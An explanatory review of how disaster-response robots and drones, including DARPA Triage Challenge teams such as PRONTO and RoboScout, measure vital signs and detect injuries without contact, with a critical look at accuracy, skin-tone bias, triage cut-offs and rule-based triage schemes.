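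- **rPPG with CHROM.** The software looked for skin anywhere on the body, because a casualty's face may be hidden. It often failed when the robot had no clear view of skin, and each reading often took about 45 seconds to compute. The team rejected it.
- **MTTS-CAN, a ready-made neural network.** Its readings looked reasonable, so the team used it in the first year of the DARPA Triage Challenge. Further analysis suggested that it tended to give a heart rate of 72 to 78 whatever the true rate was.
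- **Millimetre-wave radar.** This gave promising results when people sat still, but movement could drown out the heartbeat. The team used it in the second year, which included night scenarios where the cameras couldn't record the 10 seconds of video that the network needed.

The network's failure shows how easily a test can mislead. If volunteers' heart rates are spread evenly between 60 and 90 beats per minute, a program that always answers 75 will have a root-mean-square error of 8.7, well below the 14.3 from the drone study. The same program would answer 75 for someone bleeding to death with a heart rate of 140. An accuracy figure is only useful if the test included abnormal heart rates, as Mösch and colleagues' test did.

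PRONTO's radar emits radio waves about 5 mm long in "chirps", pulses of steadily changing frequency. Software uses the echoes to measure the distance to the chest, then tracks the echo's phase, the point in its cycle at which the wave returns. If the chest moves by d, the phase shifts by 4πd/λ, where λ is the wavelength. A heartbeat moves the chest by a fraction of a millimetre, but even 0.1 mm shifts the phase by 14 degrees. Breathing moves the chest by several millimetres, which shifts the phase by more than a full cycle.

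The software separates heartbeat from breathing by frequency, looking for the heartbeat between 60 and 180 cycles a minute and for breathing below that. Breathing isn't a smooth wave, so a casualty who breathes 33 times a minute also produces weaker chest movements at 66 and 99 cycles a minute, and the software can mistake either for a heartbeat. It will also miss any heart rate below 60, which is normal in a fit soldier but can be a warning sign after a head injury.

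Radar works in the dark, through clothing and on any skin colour. Movement interferes with it, though, and Mösch and colleagues warn that movement of the platform affects radar more than cameras. PRONTO's robots therefore stop before measuring, and the casualty is asked over a loudspeaker to keep still. Someone who is confused, having a seizure or in severe pain may not be able to.

### Breathing at the nose and chest

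Breathing is easier to measure than heart rate because it moves the body more. A healthy adult takes 12 to 20 breaths a minute, according to *Implementation of Thermal Camera for Non-Contact Physiological Measurement* (2021).

A thermal camera can detect breathing at the nose, because exhaled air usually differs in temperature from the air around it. Hughes and colleagues' software finds the face, outlines the nostrils, and averages the temperature there in each frame. It then removes slow drift, such as that caused by the sensor warming up, and counts the peaks. In their tests, the method worked best when breath and skin were at least 5°F (about 3°C) warmer or colder than the surroundings, so it's likely to fail on a very hot day. Under those conditions, they report "roughly 90% agreement" with a chest belt, though they don't define agreement.

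They also describe the method as robust to movement because the software follows the face, but it discards frames in which the head moves beyond a small limit. A restless casualty may therefore get no reading, and anyone lying face down will get none. PRONTO's second-year robots used the thermal reading when available and radar otherwise. Nemoto, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Posture-Adaptive Non-Contact Respiratory Rate Measurement Inside a Moving Ambulance*, combine thermal and colour cameras in a vehicle, where both the patient and the sensors move.

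Chest movement can also show up in ordinary video. Mishra (2025), in *A Robotic Disaster Response System for Autonomous Inspection, Respiration Rate Estimation*, describes the method that Carnegie Mellon's Team Chiron used in the first year of the Challenge:

1. An operator drives the robot to within a few steps of the casualty, no closer than 1 m, and zooms the camera in on the upper body.
2. Software compares successive frames and estimates the direction in which each point of the image moved. It ignores how far the point moved, since that depends on build, clothing and distance.
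3. For each pixel, a Fourier transform finds the strongest rhythm in those directions.
4. The software discards pixels with rhythms outside 5 to 60 cycles a minute and keeps only those with the strongest rhythms.
5. The most common rate among the remaining pixels becomes the breathing rate.

In Mishra's two examples from the competition, the software estimated 24 breaths a minute when the true rate was 23.8, and 13.5 when it was 12. These are selected successes, so they are weak evidence of how often the method works. It can fail when the casualty moves, because rocking in pain, for example, may produce a stronger rhythm than breathing.

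Mishra proposes separating the video's fine detail, which shows breathing, from its coarse detail, which shows only large movements. Software could then cut the seconds with large movements. The one demonstration doesn't establish that this improves accuracy, because the person happened to move in time with their breathing, so the uncorrected video would have given much the same breathing rate.

A depth camera measures the chest's movement directly by timing how long infrared light takes to return from it. The camera emits this light itself, so it should also work in the dark. Regli and Serrano, in *A Deployable Sensor Platform for Contactless Health Observations in Uncontrolled Environments*, put one in a small package that a robot could leave beside a casualty. Their system measures movement over each lung separately and, if the two breathing rates differ, uses the rate from the lung with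 the larger visible area.

Hughes and colleagues tested two more sensors. An event camera, which records only changes in brightness, measured breathing rate to within 4 breaths a minute when people kept still, but often failed if they moved even slightly. A simpler pulsed radar worked from in front of the chest but not from the side.

### Measured accuracy

| People measured | What and how | Platform and distance | Result | Source |
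|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 healthy volunteers, seated, clean skin | Heart rate, colour camera | Hovering drone, 5 m | Root-mean-square error 14.3 beats; limits of agreement −28.5 to 27.5; 33% of recordings unusable | Mösch and colleagues |
| 3 volunteers, seated, all clothing | Heart rate, infrared and depth camera | Stationary package, 1.5 m | 12.5% of readings within 10% of the true rate | Regli and Serrano |
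| Same 3, at a desk, light clothing | Breathing, depth camera | Same | 85% within 10% | Regli and Serrano |
| Same 3, on the floor, light clothing | Breathing, depth camera | Same | 73% within 10% | Regli and Serrano |
| Volunteers, indoors and outdoors | Breathing, thermal camera | Ground robot's camera, distance not given | About 90% agreement with a chest belt | Hughes and colleagues |
| Same 3, at a desk, chest under a winter jacket | Breathing, depth camera | Stationary package, 1.5 m | 65% within 10% | Regli and Serrano |
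| Same 3, on the floor, chest under a winter jacket | Breathing, depth camera | Same | 53% within 10% | Regli and Serrano |
| Moving volunteers | Heart rate, radar | Ground robot, distance not given | Movement can hide the heartbeat; no figure | Hughes and colleagues |
| People with bloody or dusty skin | Either rate | – | No figure | None of these studies |

Nearly all the figures come from healthy people who kept still. The only figures for partly covered people come from three volunteers in winter jackets, and the jackets reduced the share of accurate breathing readings by 20 percentage points. One volunteer noticed that the stiff jacket puffed out in front of the chest when they sat on the floor, which may have hidden the movement underneath.

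The studies also calculate errors differently, and none gives a mean absolute error, the simplest measure for comparing systems. An error of 10% is 1.2 breaths a minute for someone who takes 12 and 3.3 for someone who takes 33. According to Mishra, DARPA accepts any estimate within 3 breaths a minute of the true rate.

Moving the camera closer can improve a heart-rate reading. With the same lens, a face at 1 m covers 25 times as many pixels as one at 5 m, which can cut the random noise in the average colour to a fifth. The University of Maryland's RoboScout team mounted a 4K camera on a four-legged robot's arm, as Fabbretti (2026) reports in *Perros robot y drones capaces de detectar heridos ganan 1,5 millones*. Software estimates heart rate from changes in skin colour, and a 3D camera measures breathing from chest movement. The team won the Challenge's award for the most accurate vital signs.

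RoboScout's success suggests that PRONTO's trouble with rPPG came at least partly from its view of the casualty. An arm can reach round to uncovered skin, but a fixed camera on a low robot can't. However, Fabbretti gives no error figures, and the most accurate system in a competition may still be inaccurate. Charles River Analytics says its POINTER robot also uses an arm to hold its sensors about a metre from the casualty.

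At 50 m, a face would cover a hundredth as many pixels as it did in the 2023 study, so a drone searching from that height would need a much longer lens, which magnifies every vibration, or would have to descend to each casualty in turn.

### Skin tone

Melanin absorbs light, so darker skin reflects less of it to the camera, which makes the pulse signal weaker relative to the noise. Mösch and colleagues warn that this could put people with darker skin at a disadvantage in triage. They couldn't measure the effect because most of their volunteers were white.

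Some of the clearest figures on skin tone come from wristbands, which detect the same changes in blood flow but touch the skin and supply their own light. In *Validity of heart rate measurements in wrist-based monitors across skin tones* (2025), the average error at rest was 2.3 beats a minute for people with light skin and 3.0 for those with dark skin. During hard exercise, it was 3.5 for light skin and 16.5 for dark skin. This suggests that tests at rest can miss a large difference that appears once people move. However, the groups at rest had only eight or nine people each. Mulholland, MacDonald and colleagues (2025) also report, in *Influence of skin pigmentation on the accuracy and data quality*, that earlier studies of skin tone and optical heart-rate sensors disagree.

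There is less evidence for cameras at a distance. *The Evaluation of Remote Monitoring Technology Across Participants With Different Skin Tones* (Talukdar, De Deus and Sehgal, 2023) attributes part of the uncertainty to a lack of studies. Public rPPG datasets also make the question hard to answer. *Demographic bias in public remote photoplethysmography datasets* (2025) had to estimate skin tones from labels such as "White", "Asian" or "varying skin tones", and warns that the estimates are imprecise.

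PRONTO's rPPG software could also fail on dark skin, because it selected skin by checking whether each pixel fell within a set range of colours. If that range was too narrow, the software would discard dark skin before looking for a pulse. Hughes and colleagues don't report results by skin tone. Radar and depth cameras avoid this problem, which is a good reason to carry one of them even when rPPG works well in daylight.

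### Blood, dust, darkness and shock

Blood and dust can cover the skin that rPPG needs. Mösch and colleagues expect heavy blood and dirt to significantly impair their readings, but they tested only clean faces. Software that selects skin by colour could also mistake a bloodstain for skin and include an area with no pulse in its average.

In low light, a camera needs either longer exposures, which reduce the frame rate, or more amplification, which adds noise. At night, PRONTO's cameras combine several exposures into one clear still image. This helps with finding wounds, but measuring a pulse requires a steady run of comparable frames. Thermal cameras, depth cameras and radar are better suited to the dark.

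Shock is a more basic problem for rPPG. When someone loses a lot of blood, the body narrows the blood vessels in the skin to keep blood flowing to the heart and brain. The skin turns pale and cold, and its colour changes less with each heartbeat. This weakens the signal just as heart rate usually rises and the reading matters most. Cold weather has a similar effect on uninjured people's skin.

Tests with role-players can't reveal this weakness because role-players have normal circulation. None of the studies in the table measured people in shock. Researchers could safely imitate blood loss in a laboratory by applying suction to a volunteer's lower body, which draws blood into the legs. They could then compare rPPG with a contact sensor as the suction increases to find the point at which the camera stops detecting the pulse.

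### When an error crosses a cut-off

A small measurement error can change a casualty's priority category if the true value is near a cut-off. For example, START classes a casualty who takes more than 30 breaths a minute as immediate. Suppose a casualty takes 33, and the sensor has no systematic error but has normally distributed random errors with a standard deviation of 4. The cut-off is 0.75 standard deviations below the true rate, so about 23% of readings will fall on the wrong side of it. Unless another check catches the error, those readings would put the casualty in too low a category.

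Lowering the software's cut-off reduces these errors but creates others:

| True breathing rate | Readings above 30 | Readings above 27 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.6% | 4% |
| 24 | 7% | 23% |
| 27 | 23% | 50% |
| 30 | 50% | 77% |
| 33 | 77% | 93% |
| 36 | 93% | 99% |

With a cut-off of 27, the sensor misses 7% of people who take 33 breaths a minute, but it wrongly flags half of those who take 27. The best cut-off depends on how many casualties have rates just below the cut-off and how scarce treatment is.

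Averaging four independent readings would halve the standard deviation to 2 and also cut the missed share to 7%, without flagging more people who breathe at 27. However, PRONTO's sensors record for 10 to 15 seconds per reading, so four readings would take up to a minute per casualty. Averaging also would not reduce an error that is the same every time, such as one caused by a thick jacket.

Only about 55% of the sensor's readings in this example would fall within DARPA's tolerance of 3 breaths per minute. Even a reading within that tolerance can put a casualty in the wrong category. If the true rate is 32 and the sensor gives 29, START's breathing check won't mark the casualty as immediate, as it would at the true rate. A competition score for vital signs therefore can't replace a count of how many casualties ended up in the wrong category.

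Mösch and colleagues defend their heart-rate error by arguing that responders need to know only whether a rate is above or below a threshold. Their argument holds for rates far from the threshold, but with a threshold of 120 and their error of 14.3, about 24% of readings for someone with a true rate of 130 would fall below the threshold.

Filters can cause a more serious error at START's cut-off. Hughes and colleagues give the typical range of breathing as 0.1 to 0.5 cycles a second, or 6 to 30 breaths a minute. A filter that stopped at the top of this range would weaken or remove the main breathing rhythm of anyone who breathes faster than 30 times a minute, and START's breathing check is meant to find these people. Regli and Serrano's software searches for rates up to 40 breaths a minute, and Mishra's for rates up to 60.

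### No breathing or no reading

START can class a casualty who isn't breathing as dead, so a robot must distinguish between someone who isn't breathing and someone whose breathing it can't measure. In Regli and Serrano's software, a breathing rate of zero from one lung can mean that something blocked the camera's view of that lung. The software then uses the reading from the other lung, but if it reported a zero, another program could treat the casualty as having stopped breathing.

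Mishra's software has the opposite problem, as its published steps can produce a breathing rate for a dead person. It keeps the pixels with the strongest rhythms compared with the rest of the image, however weak those rhythms are, and random noise will usually leave some pixels with a rhythm between 5 and 60 cycles a minute. Requiring a minimum signal strength would help. Mösch and colleagues' heart-rate software does this and also discards stretches of signal that are too noisy.

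Competitions can hide this problem. Some casualties in the Challenge are manikins without a heartbeat, and PRONTO uses an image model to recognise them so that it can interpret their heart rates correctly. This improves its competition score but doesn't help with a real casualty whose heart has stopped.

A person's chest can move even when they aren't breathing effectively. In *Real-time breath recognition by movies from a small drone* (2021), pilots landed a small drone on a person's body, and evaluators used its video to classify the person as "breathing" or "no breathing". They couldn't distinguish gasping from normal breathing. Gasps can continue for a short time after the heart stops, when the person needs resuscitation. A program that reports only the dominant rhythm could record gasps as slow breathing. Mishra's software also checks how much the rate varies over time, which might catch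 irregular gasps, but the thesis doesn't report how accurate this check is.

### What normal readings can hide

A correct reading can still be misleading, because a healthy adult can lose a lot of blood before heart rate or breathing changes much. Trauma courses often teach that losing up to 15% of blood volume, about 750 ml, has little effect on either. Heart rate typically passes 100 beats a minute after that, but breathing often doesn't exceed 30 breaths a minute until the person has lost about 30% of their blood. Patients vary widely around these figures. Some medicines, such as beta blockers, keep the heart rate low during bleeding.

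Normal vital signs can't rule out internal bleeding, so a robot that measures them perfectly will still miss some badly injured people soon after an explosion. Abnormal readings can mislead too, because fear, pain and running raise heart and breathing rates in people without serious injuries.

Regli and Serrano's package stays beside casualties who seemed well enough to wait and takes repeated readings to detect whether they get worse. But the readings have to be accurate enough to show a change. If each breathing rate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 4 breaths a minute, the difference between two readings has an error with a standard deviation of 5.7. A rise from 20 to 26 could then easily be measurement error, so the package would need many readings to detect it.

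### Blood pressure and oxygen

Blood pressure and oxygen saturation would help fill these gaps, but both are much harder to measure without contact. A blood-pressure cuff squeezes an artery until the blood stops flowing, which can't be done from a distance. Researchers have tried to estimate blood pressure from the shape of the pulse wave or from its delay between two parts of the body. These estimates usually need a cuff reading from the same person first, which a robot won't have for a stranger. Mösch and colleagues see measuring blood pressure this way only as a future possibility, if rPPG signals improve.

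A finger clip measures oxygen saturation by shining red and infrared light into the skin and comparing how strongly each one pulses. It controls both lights and keeps other light out. An outdoor camera relies on changing daylight, and the red pulse is much weaker than the green one that rPPG mostly uses, so small errors in either colour have a large effect on the estimate.

START needs neither measurement, and heart rate can't replace its circulation check, because a heart can beat 130 times a minute while too little blood reaches the hand. POINTER carries a laser speckle imager, which shines a laser on the skin and detects blood flow from the blur that moving blood cells cause in the reflected pattern. In principle, this comes closer to that check than heart rate does, but Charles River Analytics' description gives no accuracy figures.

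Some military projects avoid measuring vital signs from a distance. *ATRACT* (Ahmad, Pina and Pradhan, 2026) describes a system in which a drone finds injured soldiers and wearable sensors supply their vital signs. These sensors need no view of the skin or chest, but people must be wearing them before they get hurt. An army can equip its soldiers with them, but few civilians caught in a building collapse would have a sensor that rescuers could read.

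## Recognising injuries and alertness

A person with a cut artery in the thigh can bleed to death within minutes, yet their heart rate and breathing may be normal at first. Robots therefore also look for visible injuries and test whether the casualty is alert. *A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage* (Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues, 2026) lists nine such findings that teams in the DARPA Triage Challenge report for each casualty: severe bleeding, breathing distress, injuries to the head, torso, arms and legs, and the state of the eyes, speech and movement.

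### PRONTO's injury models

PRONTO's ground robots photograph each casualty from two angles. In the first year of the Challenge, Hughes and colleagues analysed these photographs with LLaVA-8B, a vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) on labelled photographs of about 50 casualties. The model needed about 24 GB of graphics memory and the robots had only 20 GB, so the robots sent the photographs by radio to a base station that they all shared. Processing took up to 30 seconds per casualty, so eleven casualties could take five and a half minutes. According to Mishra, teams had 20 minutes for a run.

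In the second year, the team used three methods that run on the robot itself:

- NVILA-Lite-2B is a smaller vision-language model, which the team fine-tuned on about 500 casualties. Software asks it a series of short yes/no questions, such as whether there is an injury to the torso, because long prompts had made small models less accurate.
- DINOv3 is an image model that turns a photograph into a list of numbers describing its content. For each finding, a small network trained on the same casualties converts these numbers into "present" or "absent".
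- Grounding DINO draws boxes around whatever a text prompt names. Software cuts the casualty out of the background, locates the joints, and then prompts for "wound", "blood" and "amputation". If the centre of a box is close enough to the head, for example, the software reports a head injury.

The table compares these methods on the team's validation images. The last column gives results for Carnegie Mellon's Team Chiron, whose robots assessed 20 casualties in the Challenge's first round. These results include only the detection programs' output, before another program inferred the missing values.

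| Finding | NVILA-Lite-2B | DINOv3 | Grounding DINO | Team Chiron, correct reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe bleeding | 47.8% | 50.5% | 43.9% | 6 of 12 |
| Head injury | 79.1% | 69.1% | 83.5% | None made |
| Torso injury | 74.6% | 52.1% | 62.6% | None made |
| Arm injury | 68.7% | 55.3% | 54.0% | 3 of 14 |
| Leg injury | 64.2% | 35.6% | 48.2% | 8 of 14 |
| Eyes | 80.6% | 56.9% | 56.8% | 0 of 1 |
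| Speech | – | – | – | 3 of 8 |
| Movement | – | – | – | None made |
| Breathing distress | – | – | – | 5 of 6 |

PRONTO uses whichever method scored best for each finding. Severe bleeding is the most urgent finding, but even the best method was right about it only about half the time, no better than guessing on a yes/no question. Team Chiron's software was also right half the time.

Each NVILA percentage matches a whole number of cases out of 67 (32 for bleeding, for example), so the team probably tested it on 67 cases. With so few, its true accuracy on bleeding could be from about 36% to 60%, and DINOv3's small lead may be due to chance.

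The higher scores are also hard to interpret, because Hughes and colleagues don't report the share of casualties with each injury. If 80% had no head injury, a program that always output "no" would be 80% accurate and miss every head injury. They also don't report recall and false-alarm rates separately.

PRONTO reports an injury if either photograph produces a "yes". This makes sense for a wound visible from only one side, but it adds false alarms. Suppose one photograph reveals 70% of wounds and gives a false alarm for 15% of uninjured people. If errors in the two photographs are independent, the rule finds 91% of wounds and wrongly flags 28% of uninjured people. With four photographs, it would wrongly flag 48%.

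### Why severe bleeding is hard to recognise

The severity of bleeding depends on how fast blood is leaving the body, but a photograph shows only how much has collected in view. Soil soaks up blood, while a small amount can spread widely on a wet road. A casualty whose bleeding has already been stopped with a tourniquet may look worse than one whose artery has just torn. Video could show whether a pool is growing, but PRONTO's injury models use still images.

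Some models also seem to rely mainly on colour. In a project for Team Chiron at Carnegie Mellon University, students marked body parts with dots on drone images before giving them to a vision-language model. They scored it with the F1 measure, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a program finds most true cases and raises few false alarms. The dots raised the average score across all findings from 16 to 19.6, still very low. For bleeding, the best score (39.6) came when the students deliberately gave the model the wrong positions. They concluded that it made little use of the positions and relied on colour. If so, it could also mistake red clothing or paint for blood.

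Thermal images can correct some of these mistakes. The Carnegie Mellon University team found that smoke could make a model report blood on a casualty's torso when it had only a colour image, but not when it also had a thermal image. Adding thermal images cut one model's false reports of pooled blood from 12 to 5. But another model mistook an amputated leg and the blood around it for the casualty's head, so the students began marking body parts.

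### Missing limbs

Mishra considered training a program to recognise amputations directly, but there were too few images of amputees. Team Chiron's method instead uses a mistake that joint detectors make. If someone's lower leg is missing, the detector usually places the ankle close to the knee, with high confidence.

The robot films the casualty from several sides, and software calculates each joint's position in three dimensions, ignoring views that disagree with the rest. The software reports a possible amputation if a forearm or lower leg is less than 40% as long as the upper part of the same limb, or if any part of a limb is less than half as long as the same part on the other side.

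The method gave the right answer in three examples, two of people with all their limbs and one of a manikin missing both lower legs. But during the competition, an operator under time pressure couldn't get a clear view of one casualty's right side. The joint positions there were so unreliable that the software reported a missing right arm. For the second year, the team developed a robot that circles the casualty by itself.

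Even with better views, the method couldn't detect a missing hand or foot, because the detector's skeleton ends at the wrists and ankles. It would also flag someone who lost a leg years ago, even though that person may not be bleeding.

### Breathing distress

Someone can breathe at a normal rate and still be struggling for air, so teams report breathing distress separately from breathing rate. The Carnegie Mellon University project looks for three visible signs: an abnormal position of the head or neck, a blue tint to the skin caused by lack of oxygen, and the tripod position, in which a person sits leaning forward on their arms. The blue tint is harder to see on dark skin, and an unconscious person can't hold the tripod position.

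Unusual chest movements are another sign, but Rusiecki and colleagues warn that a drone's own movement can mask them. Team Chiron's programs assessed only six of the 20 casualties for breathing distress and got five right. Hughes and colleagues give no accuracy figure for detecting breathing distress.

### Testing alertness

Hospitals often measure alertness with the Glasgow Coma Scale, which scores eye opening, speech and movement. The Challenge uses the same three signs. Teams report eyes as open or closed, and speech and movement as normal, abnormal or absent. They can also enter "NT", the usual medical abbreviation for "not testable".

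PRONTO's robot plays instructions through a loudspeaker and records the casualty's reply with a directional microphone. Whisper, a speech-recognition program, turns the reply into text, and NVILA assesses whether it is coherent and mentions any injuries. NVILA also assesses from the photographs whether the casualty's eyes are open. To detect movement, software compares the positions of the casualty's joints in three video frames.

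The University of Maryland's RoboScout team won the Challenge, according to *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* (Violante, 2026). The team gave its robot dog a large language model so that it could hold a conversation. In a demonstration described in WTOP's *U.Md.’s robot dog ‘Spot’ may soon be first on scene* (2025), the robot approached a mannequin with a gunshot wound to the leg and asked what had happened. *Deployment of Large Vision and Language Models for Real-Time Robotic Triage* (Mangel, 2024) describes a related chatbot that asks casualties where they feel pain and uses the answers to infer what injuries they may have.

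START's last step tests whether the casualty can follow a command, but none of PRONTO's checks does. A person can speak clearly and still be too confused to do what someone asks, and someone who can follow commands may be unable to speak because of a broken jaw. Joint movement and open eyes don't show that a casualty can follow commands either, since joints also move during a seizure and a dead person's eyes may be open.

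A robot could test alertness directly by asking the casualty to raise a hand and checking whether the wrist goes up. PRONTO already asks casualties to keep still for its radar, so its software could record whether someone who was moving stops when asked.

Whisper, a speech recognition model, sometimes produces fluent sentences from silence or background noise. If it did this beside an unconscious casualty, the robot could report normal speech, which might put the person in too low a priority category. The Challenge's courses include explosion sounds, according to Meta's *How DINO and SAM are Helping Modernize Essential Medical Triage Practices* (2025), so they could reveal such errors if teams published how often they happened. Hughes and colleagues give no accuracy figures for speech or movement.

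### ATRACT

Ahmad and colleagues described ATRACT, their British battlefield system of drones and wearable sensors, in May 2026. To develop it, they filmed healthy young cadets who wore a sensor on a chest strap and acted out six scripts. The team counted four scripts as injured (an arm injury, a head injury, limping, and walking then collapsing) and two as uninjured (crawling and running).

A detector tracks each cadet, and software crops the video to show only that person. One neural network uses 512 numbers to summarise the person's movement and posture. Another uses 128 numbers to summarise the heart rate, breathing rate, posture and movement that the strap recorded. The system joins the two lists and uses them to choose one of the six actions.

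The cadets were healthy, so the team altered their vital-sign readings with a generative model trained on records from more than 90 intensive-care patients. The model made the readings for arm injuries resemble bleeding, those for head injuries resemble brain injury, and those for collapses resemble cardiac arrest.

The system chose the right action 85.7% of the time with video and altered readings, and 71.4% of the time with video alone. These figures equal six sevenths and five sevenths, and nearly all the other accuracy figures in the paper are also sevenths, so the team probably tested the system on only seven clips, or a small multiple of seven. If there were seven, the improvement came from a single clip, and the true accuracy with both inputs could be anywhere from 42% to almost 100%.

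The altered readings could also have made the task too easy. The changes depended on which action the cadet was performing, so if the team altered the test readings as well, those readings partly revealed the action. A larger video network also reached 85.7% without altered readings, which suggests that they may not be necessary. However, it misclassified the head injury as an arm injury, while ATRACT's network misclassified the arm injury as a collapse.

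These results show, at most, that software can distinguish a few acted movements in drone video. Ahmad and colleagues intend the system to grade injuries as low, mild or severe, but they didn't test how accurately it does so. The six actions don't include lying still, which would matter most in triage. Crawling is classed as uninjured in the test, but a soldier with a broken leg may only be able to crawl.

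### Training on make-up wounds

Rusiecki and colleagues found no public, standardised dataset they could use to train mass-casualty triage software. Their system therefore combines findings using rules from medical experts, but the programs that detect injuries still need training images.

Most of these images show people and manikins with make-up wounds. Hughes and colleagues used images from DARPA and also photographed their own volunteers and manikins, work they describe as extremely time-consuming. The RoboScout team collected sensor data on trauma manikins and used AI models to generate more images, according to the University of Maryland's *RoboScout Research Highlights*. The Carnegie Mellon students had about 9,000 colour images with matching thermal images.

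A dataset with many images can be less varied than it seems, because a thousand photographs of one role-player show only one set of injuries. As with the aerial detectors, test scores will also be too high if photographs of the same role-player appear in both the training and test sets.

Robots have particular trouble with rare injuries. In the University of Maryland's *Robot-Assisted Triage*, RoboScout engineer Josh Gaus explains that robots can overlook a casualty with a missing limb if their training data contained no similar case, whereas people handle such cases well.

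Generated images could fill some of these gaps, but only if they are realistic. The Carnegie Mellon students tried to turn colour photographs into thermal images to train on more than the 9,000 pairs. Even the best ready-made program produced little more than a grey copy of the photograph. It didn't show shaded ground as cooler or a body in the sun as warmer, so a model trained on its output could learn the wrong temperature patterns.

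None of these teams has reported a test on real wounds, so nobody knows how much accuracy their software would lose outside an exercise. There are several reasons to expect a loss:

- Real blood clots and darkens as it dries, while stage blood may stay bright red. This matters for software that relies on colour.
- Fresh blood is warm when it leaves the body. Stage blood is usually at air temperature, so software trained on thermal images of it could learn to look for cold patches.
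- Manikins are the easiest way to show a missing leg. If most amputations in the training images are on manikins, a program may learn to recognise manikins instead of amputations.

Trauma centres could run a first test by photographing consenting patients on arrival, before staff remove their clothes and clean their wounds, and comparing the software's reports with the doctors' findings. PRONTO's team includes trauma surgeons and RoboScout works with a medical school, so both are well placed to try this. The lighting would be better than at a disaster, but poor results would still be a clear warning.

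### Internal bleeding and hidden wounds

A ruptured spleen can kill someone without leaving a mark on the skin. Cameras can at best detect indirect signs, such as pale skin or a swollen abdomen, and these may appear late. Questions like those Mangel's chatbot asks are useful because a casualty who can talk might report severe abdominal pain, but an unconscious casualty can't answer them.

Doctors often look for internal bleeding with an ultrasound exam called FAST, which can reveal blood in the abdomen or around the heart. UM Ventures describes a University of Maryland robot that performs this scan semi-autonomously, using force sensing to control how hard it presses and avoiding surface wounds and bandages. Its inventors designed it for ambulances and helicopters. The scan requires touching the patient, so it can't help a drone or robot that assesses people from a distance.

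Wounds under clothing are visible only if blood soaks through or the cloth is torn, and blood barely shows on a black jacket. A casualty lying on their back may also have a large wound underneath that stays hidden from the camera even if the robot circles them. Medics cut clothes open, roll the casualty over and feel underneath for blood, but none of the robots described here does any of these things.

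The software can avoid reporting a hidden wound as absent. For each body region, the Carnegie Mellon project has separate labels for "no wound" and "not assessable", and it also labels whether the robot managed a close inspection. PRONTO's questions allow only yes or no. If neither photograph shows the casualty's back, the software can still report that the torso has no injury, and a medic may assume that a robot has checked it.

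### Casualties who don't answer

A casualty who doesn't answer a robot may be unconscious, but they may also be deaf, frightened of the machine or unable to understand English. Hearing loss is especially likely after an explosion, since blasts often burst eardrums. Children may hide from a robot or refuse to speak to it. If software treated silence as a failure to follow commands, START would class all these casualties as immediate, which would be too high a priority for many of them.

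The opposite error can occur when someone answers in another language. Whisper can transcribe many languages, but a small model may misjudge whether the reply makes sense. It could classify a clear description of chest pain in Spanish as incoherent speech, and the responders would then not learn about the pain.

None of the teams has published a test with deaf people, children or people who don't speak English. Such a test would be much easier than one on real wounds, because volunteers from each group could take part in an ordinary exercise. Designers could also have the robot repeat its request in the main local languages, show it as a picture on a screen, and demonstrate it by raising its own arm if it has one. If the casualty still didn't respond, the robot should report which requests it had tried, so that a medic could tell an unresponsive casualty from one who might not have heard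 or understood.

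## Combining uncertain observations into a priority category

When a robot moves on from a casualty, it may have an estimate of the person's breathing rate that is off by several breaths a minute, a bleeding alarm from a detector that is right half the time, and no view of their back. A person or program must still combine these observations into one priority category. Developers have tried fixed rules, Bayesian networks built from experts' judgements, and models that learn from examples.

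### Fixed rules

Álvarez-García and colleagues wrote the Aerial Remote Triage System for an operator who watches a drone's video. The drone first broadcasts a message asking people who can walk to stay standing and everyone else to make some movement. Starting with those who don't respond, the operator makes four checks in order:

1. *Major bleeding.* A casualty with a heavily bleeding wound is red. Over the loudspeaker, the operator tells the casualty or a bystander to press on the wound.
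2. *Walking.* A casualty who can walk is green.
3. *Consciousness.* A casualty who can't walk but responds to messages is yellow.
4. *Signs of life.* An unconscious casualty who moves, coughs or visibly breathes is red. One who shows no sign of life is violet, meaning suspected dead until a responder has checked in person.

The rules check for heavy bleeding before walking, so someone who can walk but is bleeding heavily gets a red tag. START would tag the same person green because it first checks whether people can walk. But the rules don't check breathing in anyone who is conscious, so a woman who can wave but is struggling to breathe with a punctured lung would get only a yellow tag.

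Fifteen emergency care experts, with an average of almost 20 years' experience, reviewed the system in an online survey. The team scored each statement by its content validity ratio, which is 1 if everyone agrees, 0 if half do and −1 if nobody does, and set the minimum at 0.49. Most statements passed, but the order of the four checks scored only 0.17 and the violet category 0.33. The scores for the triage rules fit 12 respondents, not 15, so 0.17 means that seven experts agreed with the order and five didn't. Under the usual minimum for 12 experts, 0.56, the rule that major bleeding means red also fails, with a score of 0.50.

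The experts also watched drone videos of simulated emergencies. The fourth check requires spotting breathing in an unconscious casualty, but only half the experts thought a drone useful for this. The other half's doubts seem justified, because in an experiment that Álvarez-García and colleagues cite, evaluators using video from a hovering drone misjudged breathing in 30% of people lying on their backs and 36% of those lying face down.

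A survey can show that experts agree with a set of rules, but not that the rules sort casualties correctly. The team tried the system in three small simulations and calls it "mostly a theoretical model". Nobody appears to have published a field test since.

DIMaCTA, a newer set of drone rules, has the same gap. In *Aerial Innovation in Field Triage* (2026), emergency doctors agreed on a pulse of 30 beats a minute and a body temperature of 28°C as the boundaries between "emergency" and "dead", and on a pulse of 100 as the boundary between "immediate" and "delayed". Agreement was high, but current sensors can't support these cut-offs. PRONTO's radar doesn't look for heart rates below 60, and a thermal camera measures skin temperature, which can be below 28°C in a living person in winter.

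The rule-based drone system in *Automated Unmanned Aerial System for Camera-Based Semi-Automatic Triage Categorization* (2024) has been tested outdoors. It puts casualties in the top category if they have a critical heart rate, have a critical breathing rate or are not moving, and in the second category if they are sitting or lying down. Its developers reused the 2023 recordings by Mösch and colleagues and filmed 15 of the same healthy volunteers again in set poses. The software detected 75% of critical heart rates, 78% of critical breathing rates and every motionless volunteer.

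The paper gives the overall accuracy as 89% in some places and 93% in others. Either figure depends on how many warning signs each casualty showed. The software would miss 25% of casualties whose only warning sign is their heart rate, but only 5.5% (0.25 × 0.22) of those with both rates critical if the errors were independent. The true figure is probably higher, because a gust of wind can spoil both readings at once.

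Rules also need to specify what to do when a reading is missing. In the first year of the DARPA Triage Challenge, PRONTO measured breathing with a pulsed radar. When the radar gave no result, the robot reported a rate from the MTTS-CAN neural network. Hughes and colleagues found that this network tended to give average breathing rates, as it did with heart rates. Responders could therefore receive a normal breathing rate when the radar measurement had failed.

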